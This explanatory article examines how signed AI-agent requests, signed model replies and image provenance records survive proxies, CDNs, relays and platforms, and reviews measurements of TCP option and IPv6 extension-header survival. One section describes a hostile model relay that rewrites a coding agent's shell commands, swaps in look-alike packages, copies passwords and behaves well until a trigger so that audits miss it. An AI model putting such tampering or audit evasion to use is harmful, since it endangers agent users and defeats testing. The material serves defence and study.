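# How agent identifiers, signed records and output provenance fare in proxies, CDNs, relays and platforms

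## The path between an AI system and whoever relies on its output

AI systems increasingly attach proof of origin to what they send. Some AI agents, programs that use a model to browse, shop or write code on a person's behalf, sign their requests to websites. Engineers have designed signatures for model replies and for logs of what an agent did, and several AI companies put signed records or invisible watermarks in the pictures their models generate. These marks are meant for the recipient, such as a shop deciding whether to serve a bot or a reader wondering where a photograph came from.

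Data usually passes from sender to final recipient through intermediaries, meaning any systems that handle it along the way. Intermediaries inspect, compress, translate and re-encode the data, and many of them predate signed AI output by years. A mark survives if the final recipient receives it and can still verify it.

An office manager might ask an AI agent to buy a laptop from an online shop and to generate a picture for the company's social media page. The agent's request to the shop passes through the company's proxy, a server that inspects staff web traffic, and then through a content delivery network (CDN), a set of servers that answer for the shop's website. The model that chooses the laptop runs on a provider's servers, and its replies reach the agent through a relay, a service that forwards an application's requests to one or more model providers. The picture goes to a social platform,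 which recompresses it to save bandwidth. The recipient can still check different things at each step, and very little at some.

### Signing the request

The agent signs its request to the shop, and the signature depends on a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short string of fixed length. *HTTP Message Signatures* (Backman, Richer and Sporny), the internet standard for signing web requests and responses, uses the example text `{"hello": "world"}`, which the hash function SHA-256 turns into `X48E9qOokqqrvdts8nOJRJN3OWDUoyWxBf7kbu9DBPE=`. One extra space in the text would produce an unrelated string, and there is no known practical way to find two texts with the same SHA-256 hash. A hash therefore works as a fingerprint of the exact data. A hash alone does not protect against an intermediary, which can change the text and compute a new hash.

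A public-key signature lets a recipient detect whether an intermediary has changed a message. The signer keeps a private key secret and publishes a matching public key. The signer uses the private key to compute a signature *s* from a message *m*, normally by hashing *m* first. Anyone can then compute Verify(public key, *m*, *s*), which returns true only if the holder of the private key signed exactly *m*. An intermediary can still change *m*, but without the private key it cannot produce a new *s* that passes. This assumes the recipient has the right public key. Backman and colleagues warn that an attacker can sign a message with their own key, and a recipient who checks only that the signature matches the supplied key will accept it.

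ChatGPT's cloud browser already signs its requests this way. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, each request carries three extra headers (labelled lines that precede the content of a web message): the signature, a description of it, and the address chatgpt.com, where OpenAI publishes its public keys. Suppose the office manager's agent does the same.

### Why encryption does not settle the matter

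Most web traffic travels under Transport Layer Security (TLS), the protocol behind addresses that begin with "https". TLS hides the data passing between two computers and exposes any tampering on the way. It also requires the server to present a certificate, a signed statement from a trusted authority that a given key belongs to a given website. But TLS protects only one connection, and Backman and colleagues point out that the path from client to application may consist of several.

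A company proxy deliberately breaks the encrypted connection between an agent and a website. *The Security Impact of HTTPS Interception* (Durumeric, Ma et al., 2017) describes the process. An administrator first installs the company's own root certificate on every staff computer, so that the computers trust any certificate the company issues. When an agent on one of them tries to reach an online shop, the proxy answers with a certificate it has just generated in the shop's name, and the computer accepts it. The proxy decrypts and inspects the request, then sends it to the shop over a second TLS connection. Ending one encrypted connection and starting another in this way is called TLS termination. Both connections are encrypted, but the proxy can read and rewrite everything that passes through it. Bursztein's *Understanding the prevalence of web traffic interception*, which covers the same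 2017 study, reports that between 4% and 10% of encrypted web traffic was being intercepted, not always maliciously. Anthropic's network guide for its coding agent, Claude Code, notes that such proxies work without extra configuration once the computer trusts their root certificate.

The CDN also terminates TLS, this time with the shop's consent. HTTP Archive's *CDN* (2025), a chapter of a yearly survey of the web, found that CDNs served 35% of web pages, and 71% among the thousand most popular sites. Cloudflare served 58% of the pages that came through a CDN. A CDN can add or change headers regardless of what the website's own server sends.

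So when the request arrives, TLS assures the shop's server only that it is connected to its own CDN. The signature still ties the request to the agent's operator, if the three headers got through. OpenAI advises sites that are blocking legitimate requests to confirm that intermediate proxies preserve those headers. The shop may never check the signature itself, because Akamai, Cloudflare and Vercel do so automatically for sites that use them, and it then relies on its CDN's result.

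The relay needs no special certificate because the agent's software connects to it directly. Developers use relays to manage keys, switch between models, cut costs and keep a fallback, according to *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026). *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (Xie, Wu and colleagues, 2026) explains that the relay ends the agent's TLS session and opens another to the provider, so it holds the prompt, the reply and any passwords in the traffic as plain text. It also holds the model's tool calls, which are structured instructions, such as shell commands, that the agent then carries out. The agent cannot tell whether it received the provider's exact reply or a substitute. A reply may also pass through several intermediaries. *AEX* (2026), a proposal for signing the replies of model services, allows for a path that includes gateways, logging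 services, and software that adds default settings or policy text. Unless the provider signs its replies, the agent can verify only that it has reached the relay, not anything about the model.

The picture fares differently because it is a stored file that carries its mark inside it. Suppose the image generator attached Content Credentials, the signed record of a file's origin and edits defined by an industry standard called C2PA. That record contains a hash of the file's contents. When the platform recompresses the picture, it looks the same to a person but its bytes change, and *Authenticated Contradictions from Desynchronized Provenance and Watermarking* (2026) reports that any such re-encoding invalidates the hash. Some social media sites remove the record during upload, according to *Media Integrity and Authentication* (2026). The viewer then has to rely on whatever label the platform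 chooses to display, and IPTC, a standards body for news media, reported significant gaps in those labels from an audit by the publication Indicator in March 2026.

### The end-to-end argument

Saltzer, Reed and Clark described the general problem in *End-to-End Arguments in System Design* (1984). They argued that some functions can work completely and correctly only with the help of the applications at the two ends of a communication system. The system in between can at most supply an incomplete version, which may still be worth having for performance.

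"End-to-End Arguments in System Design" describes an accident at MIT, where several local networks passed data through gateways. Each gateway verified a checksum (a short number computed from the data) on every packet that arrived, so programmers assumed the network was reliable. But the checksum protected data only between gateways, not while it sat in a gateway's memory. One faulty gateway began to swap a pair of bytes about once in every million bytes it copied. Source files of an operating system passed through it repeatedly, and some were corrupted even though every hop's checksum had passed. Their owners had to compare the corrupted files by hand with old printed listings. With TLS termination, data is similarly protected on the links but exposed inside the machines that join them.

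Saltzer and colleagues called the end-to-end argument a guideline and "not an absolute rule", and the main difficulty in applying it is deciding where the ends are. They compared a live telephone call with a recorded voice message. A caller prefers slightly damaged sound to a delay and can ask the other person to repeat a sentence, while someone who plays a recording later prefers accuracy. A social platform handles pictures much like live speech, because people scrolling want images that load fast and look right. They have no use for a hash of the exact bytes until they ask where an image came from. The ends are also unclear for the agent's request. If the CDN verifies the signature, the CDN is the cryptographic end, and the shop is one hop beyond it.

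The argument still allows for protection on each link. A signature does not keep a message confidential, and Backman and colleagues recommend using TLS with it, partly so that nobody can capture a signature in transit and replay it.

### What an intermediary can do to a mark

Whatever the mark and whatever the network, an intermediary has four options.

| Intermediary's action | What reaches the recipient | What the recipient sees |
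|---|---|---|
| Pass | Message and mark, both intact | The check succeeds |
| Strip | The message without its mark | A message that looks as if nobody ever signed it |
| Alter | A damaged mark, or changed content beside the old mark | Usually a failed check, the same as for a forgery |
| Reject | Nothing | Silence; the sender may get an error |

Stripping is the hardest to notice, because a web request without its signature headers is still a perfectly valid request.

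Changing a signed message usually makes verification fail, but not always. The web signing standard lets the signer choose which parts of a message to cover, and anything else can change while the signature still verifies. The signature covers the content through a header that holds its hash, so a recipient who verifies the signature but doesn't check the hash against the content that arrived will accept substituted content. A harmless change can also make a message fail these checks. If an intermediary compresses the content differently, the hash no longer matches, and the intermediary would have to sign the message again itself.

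The effect of a missing or invalid mark depends on how the recipient handles it. A recipient that fails closed refuses the message, while one that fails open processes it anyway. Refusing messages with invalid marks is simple, but refusing those with missing marks requires some reason to expect a mark. One such reason is pinning, where the recipient stores in advance which key a sender uses and that this sender always signs. An ordinary online shop cannot require signatures from everyone, because its human customers do not sign their requests, so it treats an agent's request that has lost its signature like any other anonymous traffic.

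Systems tend to drift towards failing open. Backman and colleagues describe developers who turn off verification while debugging and then leave it off. Ordinary tests miss this because a valid signature gets a normal response whether or not it is checked, so testers must also send invalid signatures and confirm that they are rejected. Backman and colleagues also warn that when signatures fail constantly, an operator may turn off checking to restore service. An intermediary that accidentally breaks signatures can therefore lead an operator to remove the protection against deliberate tampering by other intermediaries.

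Failing closed can also cause problems. If a recipient rejects any message that carries even one invalid signature, an attacker can block legitimate messages by adding a bad signature next to the good one. *Long-Term Viability of Protocol Extension Mechanisms* (Thomson and Pauly, 2021) gives an older example from the domain name system, which looks up the network addresses of websites. Some of its servers could not handle a newer extension, so client software widely adopted a fallback that left the extension out for those servers. The fallback kept the servers reachable but left their faults in place. Removing it took an enormous coordinated effort, on an agreed "flag day" in 2019, and a small number of incompatible servers then became unreachable for most users.

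### Careless, commercial and malicious interference

A missing signature looks the same to the recipient whoever removed it and why. The motive matters for the remedy.

Careless interference comes from equipment whose makers or operators did not consider the mark. Thomson and Pauly attribute many of the problems they studied to mistakes, decisions made without enough context, and "simple neglect", with no adversary involved. The faulty MIT gateway and platforms that recompress every upload are examples. Claude Code has a setting that turns off request compression for company proxies that mishandle compressed requests. Firewalls that block all unfamiliar features are a borderline case, because their operators intend to block things but are not targeting this mark in particular. Careless interference is fairly predictable, so engineers can find it by testing and design around it. The main tool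 is a canonical form, an agreed rendering of the data that both signer and verifier compute, so that harmless reformatting does not invalidate the signature.

Commercial interference makes money for the intermediary. According to TLSeminar's *Understanding and Securing TLS*, researchers in 2015 exposed serious security holes in two programs that inserted advertisements into web pages, one of which came preinstalled on Lenovo PCs. An AI relay has an obvious incentive to charge for an expensive model and return a cheaper one's output. According to *VeriRouter* (2026), a client who gets a poor answer cannot tell misconduct by the relay from the ordinary limitations of the model. A better canonical form does not help here because the relay gains from the client's ignorance, so the client needs evidence from somebody other than the relay.

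Malicious interference aims to harm the recipient. Xie and colleagues describe how a hostile relay can attack a coding agent, and researchers have caught some relays abusing their position in this way. The relay can rewrite a shell command before the agent runs it, replace a software package with a hostile one that has a nearly identical name, or copy passwords from the traffic. It can also do these things only after a chosen trigger, such as a keyword or a certain number of requests, so an auditor who sends a limited set of test requests sees only good behaviour. Passing such a test is therefore weak evidence that a relay is not malicious, although testing works well against carelessness. The only strong measure Thomson and Pauly recommend is using cryptography to exclude parties that have no legitimate role in the exchange. They add that the parties at fault often do have such a role. A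 relay that the client chose is one of these parties.

Clients may also welcome some rewriting. *AEX* lets them explicitly trust intermediaries to rewrite requests or repackage replies, and distinguishes those intermediaries' changes from unexplained mismatches. A signature scheme that treated every change as an attack would constantly fail on such a path, with the consequences that Backman and colleagues predict.

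### What survival does not show

Even a mark that arrives intact supports only a narrow conclusion. A valid signature shows that the holder of a particular key signed this exact data. *Authenticated Contradictions* explains that a valid signature on a Content Credentials record certifies that the record comes from a specific key and that nobody has modified it since signing, but not that the record is true. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) separates provenance, the history of a file, from authenticity, which includes whether the content truthfully represents real events. A genuine photograph of a staged scene can have flawless provenance and still misrepresent what happened.

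The same limit applies to software. Some designs run the relay's code inside a hardware enclave, a sealed region of a processor that can prove to outsiders which program it is running. Xie and colleagues, who built such a relay, stress that this proof identifies the code but does not show that the code is benign. Their design also assumes that the provider and model are honest, so if the model itself produces a harmful command, a correctly working relay will deliver it unchanged.

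An authentic request can still be the wrong one. Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports an experiment in which the card company Visa told 22 AI agents to buy a television, a laptop and a hair appliance, with 15 shopping trips for each agent. Only 57% of the trips led to a suitable purchase or suggestion. Many of the agents misunderstood what the shopper wanted or failed to ask the right question, such as whether the television had to work with video games. If the agents had signed their requests, the signatures on the wrong orders would still have verified.

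## TCP options and the middleboxes that remove them

Network engineers were measuring what intermediaries remove from traffic long before anyone signed an AI agent's requests. One of the best-studied cases is the Transmission Control Protocol (TCP), which splits data into numbered packets, resends lost ones and puts them back in order at the other end. Each packet's header has room for options, extra fields that let engineers add features TCP did not originally have. But many packets pass through middleboxes, such as firewalls and address translators, which inspect or change traffic instead of only forwarding it. Some middleboxes delete options they don't recognise.

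### Negotiating a new feature

A TCP connection opens with a three-packet handshake, as Tran and Bonaventure explain in *Beyond socket options* (2019). The client sends a SYN packet listing the options it wants to use. The server replies with a SYN/ACK listing the ones it supports, and the client confirms with an ACK. Data packets can then carry the agreed options. A computer ignores any option it doesn't recognise, so newer software can still connect to older software.

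Multipath TCP is an extension that lets a phone spread one connection over Wi-Fi and mobile data at the same time. The phone puts an option called MP_CAPABLE in its SYN, and a server that supports the extension returns MP_CAPABLE in its SYN/ACK. Later packets carry another option that marks where each piece of data belongs. If a middlebox deletes these options, the damage depends on which packet loses them.

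If a middlebox deletes MP_CAPABLE from the SYN, the server receives an ordinary TCP request and sends an ordinary reply. Neither end turns on Multipath TCP, and the connection works as regular TCP.

Deleting the option from only the SYN/ACK is worse, because the server may then use Multipath TCP when the phone doesn't. The server has received the request and turned the feature on, but the phone has received a plain reply and left it off. Protocols can guard against this by making the client repeat the option in its next packet and having the server turn the feature off if the repeat doesn't arrive. Multipath TCP does this by repeating MP_CAPABLE in the final ACK of the handshake.

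The middlebox might also pass the handshake intact and strip the option only from data packets. Both ends then turn on a feature that cannot work, and the receiver gets data without the information it needs to put it in order. Honda, Nishida and colleagues (2011) called this possibility "extremely problematic" in *Is it Still Possible to Extend TCP?* and set out to learn how often each kind of interference happened.

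### Sending an unknown option through 142 networks

Honda and colleagues wrote a tool called TCPExposure, with a client that volunteers ran on their own computers and a server in a network that they operated themselves and knew had no middleboxes. The client sent specially built packets. The server copied the headers it received into the body of its reply, and the client compared them with what it had sent. Between September 2010 and April 2011 the tool tested 142 networks in 24 countries, including homes, public Wi-Fi hotspots, mobile networks, universities and companies.

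The unknown option was MP_CAPABLE, then a draft that no known middlebox supported. The client sent it to port 80, used for unencrypted web traffic; port 443, used for encrypted web traffic; and port 34343, which has no assigned use.

| Port | Paths tested | Option arrived | Option removed | Packet lost because of the option |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 34343 | 135 | 129 (96%) | 6 (4%) | 0 |
| 80 | 142 | 122 (86%) | 20 (14%) | 0 |
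| 443 | 142 | 133 (94%) | 9 (6%) | 0 |

The other seven paths blocked port 34343 even for ordinary packets. Every path that passed the unknown option in the handshake also passed unknown options in data packets, so Honda and colleagues never saw the worst of the three cases. They concluded that engineers could still extend TCP if the two ends negotiate a new feature in the handshake and can still communicate without it.

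Paths removed the option most often on port 80, because of proxies. Of the 20 paths that removed it there, 16 had a proxy that answered the client itself and opened a second connection to the server, as a company proxy does when it intercepts encrypted traffic. These proxies dropped the option as a side effect. On the other four paths, a middlebox deleted it. Honda and colleagues thought a small update would probably fix equipment that deletes options, but that a proxy would have to understand what the new option means.

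None of the 49 home networks removed the option, but eight of the 20 mobile networks did so on port 80. In *Inner Space for all TCP Options*, Briscoe (2015) was more pessimistic about the same data than Honda and colleagues, calling the chance of getting a new option through anything but a home network "terrible".

The sample was small and uneven. Most volunteers came from the researchers' own labs, related research projects and the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes internet standards. Of the 142 networks, 41 were in Japan and none were in Africa or India. Because every connection ended at a network without middleboxes, the results don't cover firewalls and load balancers in front of real websites. Honda and colleagues also regretted that their test could not show whether an option was removed from the SYN, which is harmless, or from the SYN/ACK, which may not be.

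In *Lessons learned*, Apple engineer Paasch warned that a new extension can confuse a middlebox's internal records and that the effects may appear long after a successful handshake. He recommended that researchers measure whole connections.

### Rewritten numbers and repackaged data

An option can arrive intact and still be wrong because a middlebox has changed something else in the packet. TCP gives every byte it sends a sequence number, starting from a value that each end picks. Some older systems picked predictable values, which made it easier for attackers to insert forged packets into a connection, so some firewalls replace the starting value with a more random one and adjust every later packet to match. Honda and colleagues found that 26 paths on port 80 (18%) rewrote sequence numbers in at least one direction, and seven of those also passed unknown options untouched. On those seven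 paths, an option that contains a sequence number would reach the other end, but the number in it would no longer match the packets.

Detal, Hesmans and colleagues (2013), in *Revealing Middlebox Interference with Tracebox*, found a middlebox that corrupted a widely used option, selective acknowledgement (SACK). A receiver uses SACK to list the data that has arrived, so that the sender can resend only what is missing. Honda and colleagues had hoped that middleboxes handled SACK correctly, since it is older than almost all of them, but this one shifted the sequence numbers and left the numbers inside the SACK option unchanged. If the shift is 1,000, for example, the sender gets a report about bytes it hasn't sent yet. In a small controlled test with a large shift, performance fell by up to 50%, so a connection can do worse with a corrupted option than with none.

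Splitting and merging packets was less of a threat. Proxies on nine paths on port 80 split large packets without copying the options onto the pieces, but they had already removed the unknown option during the handshake, so the two ends would have been using plain TCP anyway. One middlebox that wasn't a proxy merged packets, but only when they carried no options. Network cards also split packets, and all twelve models that Honda and colleagues tested copied the option onto every piece, so a new option had to work even when it was duplicated.

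### Designing Multipath TCP around the interference

The engineers who designed Multipath TCP, some of whom worked on the 2011 study, used the study's results in their design. Multipath TCP gives each path its own unbroken numbering and carries a second set of numbers, in an option, for reassembling the data. Keeping TCP's numbering and splitting the packets between Wi-Fi and the mobile network would have been simpler, but a middlebox on either path would then have seen gaps. Around a quarter of the paths in the study mishandled acknowledgements for data that the middlebox had not seen.

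This second numbering had to survive the other kinds of interference. Because network cards duplicate options, each option gives the start and length of the data it describes. Because firewalls rewrite sequence numbers, the option counts the start from the beginning of the connection on that path. Some address translators also edit the data itself, for instance by replacing a network address in a file-transfer command, which can change the data's length. Honda and colleagues had not tested for such edits, but Multipath TCP includes a checksum that detects them.

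Multipath TCP falls back to plain TCP if MP_CAPABLE disappears from the handshake or if its options don't get through on the first data packets. This works because plain TCP delivers the same data in the same order, only without the second path. APNIC's *TCP path brokenness and transport layer evolution* (2020) cites Multipath TCP as evidence that engineers can make a feature mostly middlebox-proof without hiding it through encryption, as the newer protocol QUIC does. It also recommends a planned fallback for each class of middlebox.

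In *Are TCP Extensions Middlebox-proof?*, Hesmans, Duchene and colleagues (2013) ran Linux TCP through software models of middleboxes and analysed interference with Multipath TCP in fifty real networks. *Use Cases and Operational Experience with Multipath TCP* (Bonaventure, Paasch and Detal, 2017) summarises the laboratory results. Linux fell back correctly when a middlebox removed the option from the SYN or the options from all data packets, but in one unusual case of packet splitting the two ends could fall out of sync.

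Bonaventure and colleagues also describe a server that received 184,000 Multipath TCP connections, of which only 125 fell back to plain TCP. In 34 of these, all file transfers, the checksum had caught the kind of editing that the designers expected. The count probably understates the interference, since a connection that lost its option in the SYN would have looked to the server like plain TCP from the start. Users also reported a middlebox that accepted the options in the handshake and later overwrote them, which Honda and colleagues had feared but never found. Multipath TCP fell back to plain TCP and the application was unaffected.

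### Extensions with less room to retreat

Honda and colleagues examined two other proposals, tcpcrypt and a scheme for longer options. Tcpcrypt encrypts a TCP connection whenever both ends support it. It adds to every packet a message authentication code, a short value computed with the two ends' shared secret key. The receiver silently drops any packet whose code is missing or wrong. The code doesn't cover network addresses and port numbers, because address translators legitimately change those. It covers byte positions measured from the start of the connection, so a firewall that rewrites sequence numbers doesn't invalidate it.

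Tcpcrypt cannot return to plain TCP once encryption has started, because the application is relying on that encryption. If a middlebox then repackaged the data, the authentication codes would fail and the connection would stall. Honda and colleagues found no path that both passed new options and repackaged data, and judged tcpcrypt ready to deploy but fragile.

A TCP header has room for only 40 bytes of options. A plan to let options continue into the part of the packet that normally holds data was judged unsafe for three reasons. An old server might pass the extra options to the application as data. A firewall that corrects the numbers in SACK options would not find a SACK option stored in the new space. If the extra options changed when a packet was sent again, a middlebox might treat the second copy as tampering. One path on port 80 reset the connection when the client resent a packet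 with different contents.

Briscoe proposed putting the options inside the data, where middleboxes that strip headers would leave them intact. To stay compatible with old servers, the client would open two connections at once, one ordinary and one upgraded, and drop whichever didn't suit the server. Engineers have discussed the shortage of option space since at least 2004, and it remains a problem. *TCP Extended Data Offset Option* (Touch and Eddy, 2025) had reached its sixteenth draft, and *TCP Extended Options* (Bonica and Li, 2026) proposes a new experimental option with room for 1,016 bytes. Its example of an option that doesn't fit today is an authentication option with a 384-bit code, which needs 52 bytes.

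### Losing protection without noticing

Falling back to ordinary TCP makes Multipath TCP somewhat slower, but it defeats the purpose of tcpcrypt, which is to encrypt traffic. If a middlebox removes tcpcrypt's option from the SYN, the connection still works, but without encryption. An attacker can remove the option deliberately to read the traffic. This is a downgrade, in which an intermediary makes two parties fall back to a weaker or unprotected mode. Honda and colleagues acknowledge that tcpcrypt is vulnerable to downgrades during the handshake.

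The client could refuse to continue without encryption. But if tcpcrypt's option had fared as MP_CAPABLE did in 2011, that client would have had to give up on one in seven paths on port 80, mostly because of ordinary proxies. Honda and colleagues also advised makers of middleboxes to remove unfamiliar options instead of dropping the packets, because dropped packets slow connections down and discourage people from deploying new features. This advice is sensible for spreading a feature that people can do without, but for a security feature it makes a missing option so common that nobody has reason to suspect an attack.

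Tcpcrypt lets an application check whether encryption is on and authenticate the connection itself, but this helps only if developers use these features. The client can also use pinning to treat a missing option as a failure.

Falling back can also take time. Shreedhar, Zeynali and colleagues (2022), in *A Longitudinal View at the Adoption of Multipath TCP*, fetched pages from servers over Multipath TCP and plain TCP in parallel. Where a middlebox interfered with the options, Multipath TCP was slower in about 30% of the timings and plain TCP in 10%, and some delays ran to several seconds.

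### Interference since 2011

The 2011 study required control of both ends of a path. Detal and colleagues avoided this with Tracebox, a tool that sends packets set to expire after a given number of hops. The router where a packet expires returns an error message quoting some or all of what it received, and comparing this with the original packet reveals changes and roughly where they happened. In April 2013 they ran Tracebox towards 5,000 popular websites from 72 machines on PlanetLab, a research network that should have had unrestricted internet access. The first hop removed or changed the TCP options in packets from seven of these machines.

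Tracebox also found about ten servers, including some belonging to the Chinese search engine Baidu, that seemed to support Multipath TCP but were only copying unknown options back to the sender. Shreedhar and colleagues found many more cases of this when they scanned the internet from July 2020 to December 2021. Of the addresses that appeared to support the original version of Multipath TCP, 96% on port 80 and 81% on port 443 had only returned the scanner's own key. Largely for this reason, version 1 no longer puts the client's key in the SYN, so a middlebox that copies the option back has no key to return.

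After removing the echoes, Shreedhar and colleagues counted about 16,500 addresses that really supported Multipath TCP on port 80 and 13,500 on port 443, roughly three in every 10,000 that responded. Multipath TCP's share of traffic at a Japanese academic network peaked at 0.4%. On the days in 2021 for which they could see the addresses, all of that traffic went to Apple, which controls the software on both its phones and its servers. Shreedhar and colleagues blame the low share mainly on a lack of support in clients, servers and applications.

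Most of the interference that researchers find still involves Multipath TCP. *Path-impairing Middlebox ASN-IP Lookup Service*, a website that accompanies a 2026 paper by Hilal, Albakour and colleagues, reports that Multipath TCP was involved in up to 87% of the impairments they detected in tests of opening packets that carry TCP options. Interfering middleboxes affected six times fewer address blocks under IPv6 than under IPv4, the older internet addressing system, but their number on IPv6 has tripled since 2022. Hilal and colleagues suspect that default settings are partly responsible, and their website lets network operators check whether their own equipment is removing options without their knowledge.

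## IPv6 extension headers and signed packet headers

A middlebox that doesn't recognise a TCP option usually deletes the option and forwards the packet. The Internet Protocol (IP), which carries TCP's packets between networks, has its own way of adding features, but operators tend to discard whole packets that use it.

IPv6, the newer version of IP, starts every packet with a fixed 40-byte header that holds the source and destination addresses. The sender can insert extension headers between this header and the TCP header. Each one contains a number that identifies what comes next, so a device must follow the chain from the beginning to reach the TCP header.

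New features mostly go into two of these headers. The Hop-by-Hop Options header is for routers along the path, which could use it, for example, to record the largest packet size the path supports. The original specification required every router to examine it, but since 2017 only routers configured to do so need to. The Destination Options header is for the final recipient, and routers should forward it unread. Other extension headers have fixed purposes. The Fragment header lets a sender split a packet that is too large for the path. The Authentication Header and the Encapsulating Security Payload (ESP) belong to IPsec, a set of protocols that protect IP packets.

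### How many packets arrive

For *Observations on the Dropping of Packets with IPv6 Extension Headers* (2016), Gont, Linkova and colleagues sent packets in August 2014 and June 2015 to the web, mail and name servers of popular websites and of sites that had joined a campaign to launch IPv6. Some packets carried an eight-byte Destination Options or Hop-by-Hop header containing only padding, and others were split into two fragments. Among packets sent to web servers, networks dropped 11% to 12% of those with Destination Options, 28% to 31% of the fragmented ones and 39% to 41% of those with Hop-by-Hop headers. For mail servers, the Hop-by-Hop loss was 45% to 49%.

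Of the packets with Hop-by-Hop headers that were lost on the way to web servers, between 31% and 46% were dropped outside the destination's own network. The website's operator could do nothing about those losses, because another company had set the policy.

APNIC Labs, the research arm of the Asia-Pacific internet address registry, tested the opposite direction. Its online advertisements ran a script that made people's browsers fetch pages from its servers, which added extension headers to their replies. By June 2023, 99.89% of packets with Hop-by-Hop headers were lost. For Destination Options, the loss rate was about 30% for options of up to 64 bytes and 55% at 128 bytes.

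Most of these servers ran at Linode, a hosting company owned by Akamai, so the researchers repeated the Hop-by-Hop test from a server at the University of Aberdeen. The loss was still 99.04%. Packets leaving Linode disappeared at the router where traffic exits Akamai's network, so the 99.89% mostly reflected one company's setting. Packets from Aberdeen crossed the British academic network and disappeared further on. Of the ten British consumer networks with the most test users, only Cloudflare and YouFibre accepted them. BT and several others discarded them at or just inside their entrance, and some packets never got past a transit network in between. For reasons that remain unexplained, about 16% of the packets that Linode's servers sent to users in Egypt arrived, although the traces showed them being discarded at Akamai's exit like all the others.

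*Observations on the Reachability and Evasion of Packets with IPv6 Extension Headers* (He, Jia and colleagues, 2026) reports the largest recent test, which covered 11 extension headers and 6.3 million blocks of addresses in more than 23,000 networks. The researchers sent one probe of each type to a random address in each block. Over TCP, 70.55% of plain packets demonstrably reached the destination's network, compared with 70.08% of packets with Destination Options and 61.86% of fragments.

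He and colleagues conclude that networks now treat packets with some extension headers almost like ordinary packets. However, they counted a packet as arriving when it reached the destination's network, and a firewall in front of the server could still have discarded it. They also left out Hop-by-Hop headers, partly because routers near their own machine dropped them by default.

### Why the results disagree

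The results depend heavily on where the path starts. Custura, Secchi and colleagues (2024), in *Is it possible to extend IPv6?*, used about 5,500 small measurement devices hosted by volunteers around the world. They sent packets with a Hop-by-Hop header to a server in Britain, using TCP and UDP, a simpler alternative that doesn't open a connection first. Inside the sender's own network, 68% of the UDP packets and 74% of the TCP packets were lost. The results of a study that uses only a few machines therefore largely reflect the networks that host them. Vyncke (2023), in *Just Another Measurement of Extension header Survivability (JAMES)*, tested paths between 21 cooperating servers, six of which belonged to DigitalOcean, a hosting company that discards all Hop-by-Hop packets.

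Whether a packet with an extension header gets through can also depend on its direction. In *What should networks do with IPv6 Extension Headers?*, Custura and Fairhurst took paths on which packets had disappeared in the sender's network and sent the same kind of packet in the opposite direction. Of those with Destination Options, 95% to 97% reached the original sender's network. Only 10% to 17% of those with Hop-by-Hop headers did, because transit networks discard many of them.

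| Test | Path | Destination Options arriving | Hop-by-Hop arriving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gont and colleagues, 2014–15 | To web servers | 88–89% | 59–61% |
| Vyncke, published 2023 | Between 21 cooperating servers | 94–98% | About 9% |
| APNIC Labs, 2023 | From servers to home users | About 70% | 0.11% |
| Custura and colleagues, 2022–23 | From volunteers' devices to seven servers | 83% (UDP), 57% (TCP) | 12% (UDP), 9% (TCP) |
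| Custura and colleagues, 2023 | From five locations to web and name servers | 69–77% | 12–25% |
| He and colleagues, 2026 | From one machine to 23,000 networks | 99% of the rate for plain TCP | Not tested |

These figures are for eight-byte headers, except that APNIC Labs used headers of up to 64 bytes. The first row of Custura and colleagues' results gives medians. The single machine used by He and colleagues was on an education network in Beijing, according to their July 2026 IETF slides. They argue that measuring from elsewhere would change the absolute numbers but probably not the pattern.

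The gap between TCP and UDP in the volunteers' results comes largely from routers near the sender. Some of these routers rewrite a TCP option that limits packet size, which requires finding the TCP header behind the extension headers. On the 853 paths where Custura and colleagues detected this rewriting, 48.1% of packets with Destination Options got through, as did 2.6% of packets with Hop-by-Hop headers.

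Size is another limit. In Vyncke's test, a 48-byte Destination Options header got through 94% of the time over UDP and 86% over TCP. At 64 bytes the rates were 46% and 38%, and at 512 bytes about 3%. Custura and colleagues found a similar drop and traced it to routers that read only about the first 128 bytes of a packet. An Ed25519 signature, among the shortest public-key signatures in common use, takes 64 bytes by itself, so a header carrying one would be larger than the 64-byte headers that were lost more than half the time in Vyncke's test.

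A few companies also have a large effect on the totals. In December 2022, Cloudflare began answering name-server queries that carried extension headers, which raised the share of servers that Custura and colleagues could reach with Destination Options from 57% to 70%. The share they could reach with Hop-by-Hop headers fell from 25.7% to 11.9% over the three years to that month.

### Why operators discard the packets

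*Operational Implications of IPv6 Packets with Extension Headers* (Gont, Hilliard and colleagues, 2021) explains why operators discard some packets that carry extension headers. A fast router sends only the first part of each packet to a specialised chip, which decides where the packet goes. Some high-end routers inspect up to 192 bytes and others up to 384. Routers often also need the TCP port numbers, to spread traffic over several links or to block an attack. If a long chain of extension headers pushes the port numbers past the part the chip receives, the router can forward the packet unchecked, hand it to slower software or discard it. Forwarding it may let an attacker bypass a filter, and the slower software is easy to overload, so many routers discard it.

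Hop-by-Hop headers are especially risky because many routers process them on the same general-purpose processor that manages the router. An attacker could flood that processor with these packets and keep it from managing the router. APNIC Labs could not find any production network that relied on Hop-by-Hop packets, so operators had no known benefit to weigh against the risk.

Routers can often forward packets with extension headers. In *The Razor's Edge*, Iurman and Donnet tested seven routers from several manufacturers, including a software router, with default settings. All seven forwarded every extension header, at sizes of up to 2,048 bytes. Between cloud providers on the internet, only about half of the packets got through. They attribute the difference mainly to operators' policies, although they note that some older routers have hardware limits.

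Filtering policies also depend on a network's position. According to IETF guidance, transit networks typically block only traffic with clear negative implications, while networks close to the recipient allow only traffic they expect. The stricter policy excludes new headers because they are unexpected. This is a form of ossification, in which a protocol can no longer change because deployed equipment assumes it will always look the same. Software for extension headers also gets little use, so its bugs take longer to find, and each one found gives operators another reason to block the headers.

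Some packets with extension headers get through only because firewalls don't apply their rules to them. In nearly 5,000 networks, He and colleagues found signs that firewalls blocked plain packets but let through packets with extension headers. They confirmed this on a university campus, where two routers applied their rules only if TCP or UDP came directly after the main IPv6 header and let everything else pass. By adding a Destination Options header, the researchers connected to protected login services from outside. Stricter firewalls would fix this, but they could also lower the arrival rates that He and colleagues measured.

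### The Authentication Header and address translation

IPsec's Authentication Header generally passes through networks well. In He and colleagues' tests, TCP packets with this header reached the destination's network 70.56% of the time, practically the same as plain packets, and in Vyncke's test 98.1% arrived. On government networks, however, packets with the header arrived less than half as often as plain TCP packets. These tests measured only delivery. The probes contained zeros or dummy values instead of real security data, so no recipient could have verified them.

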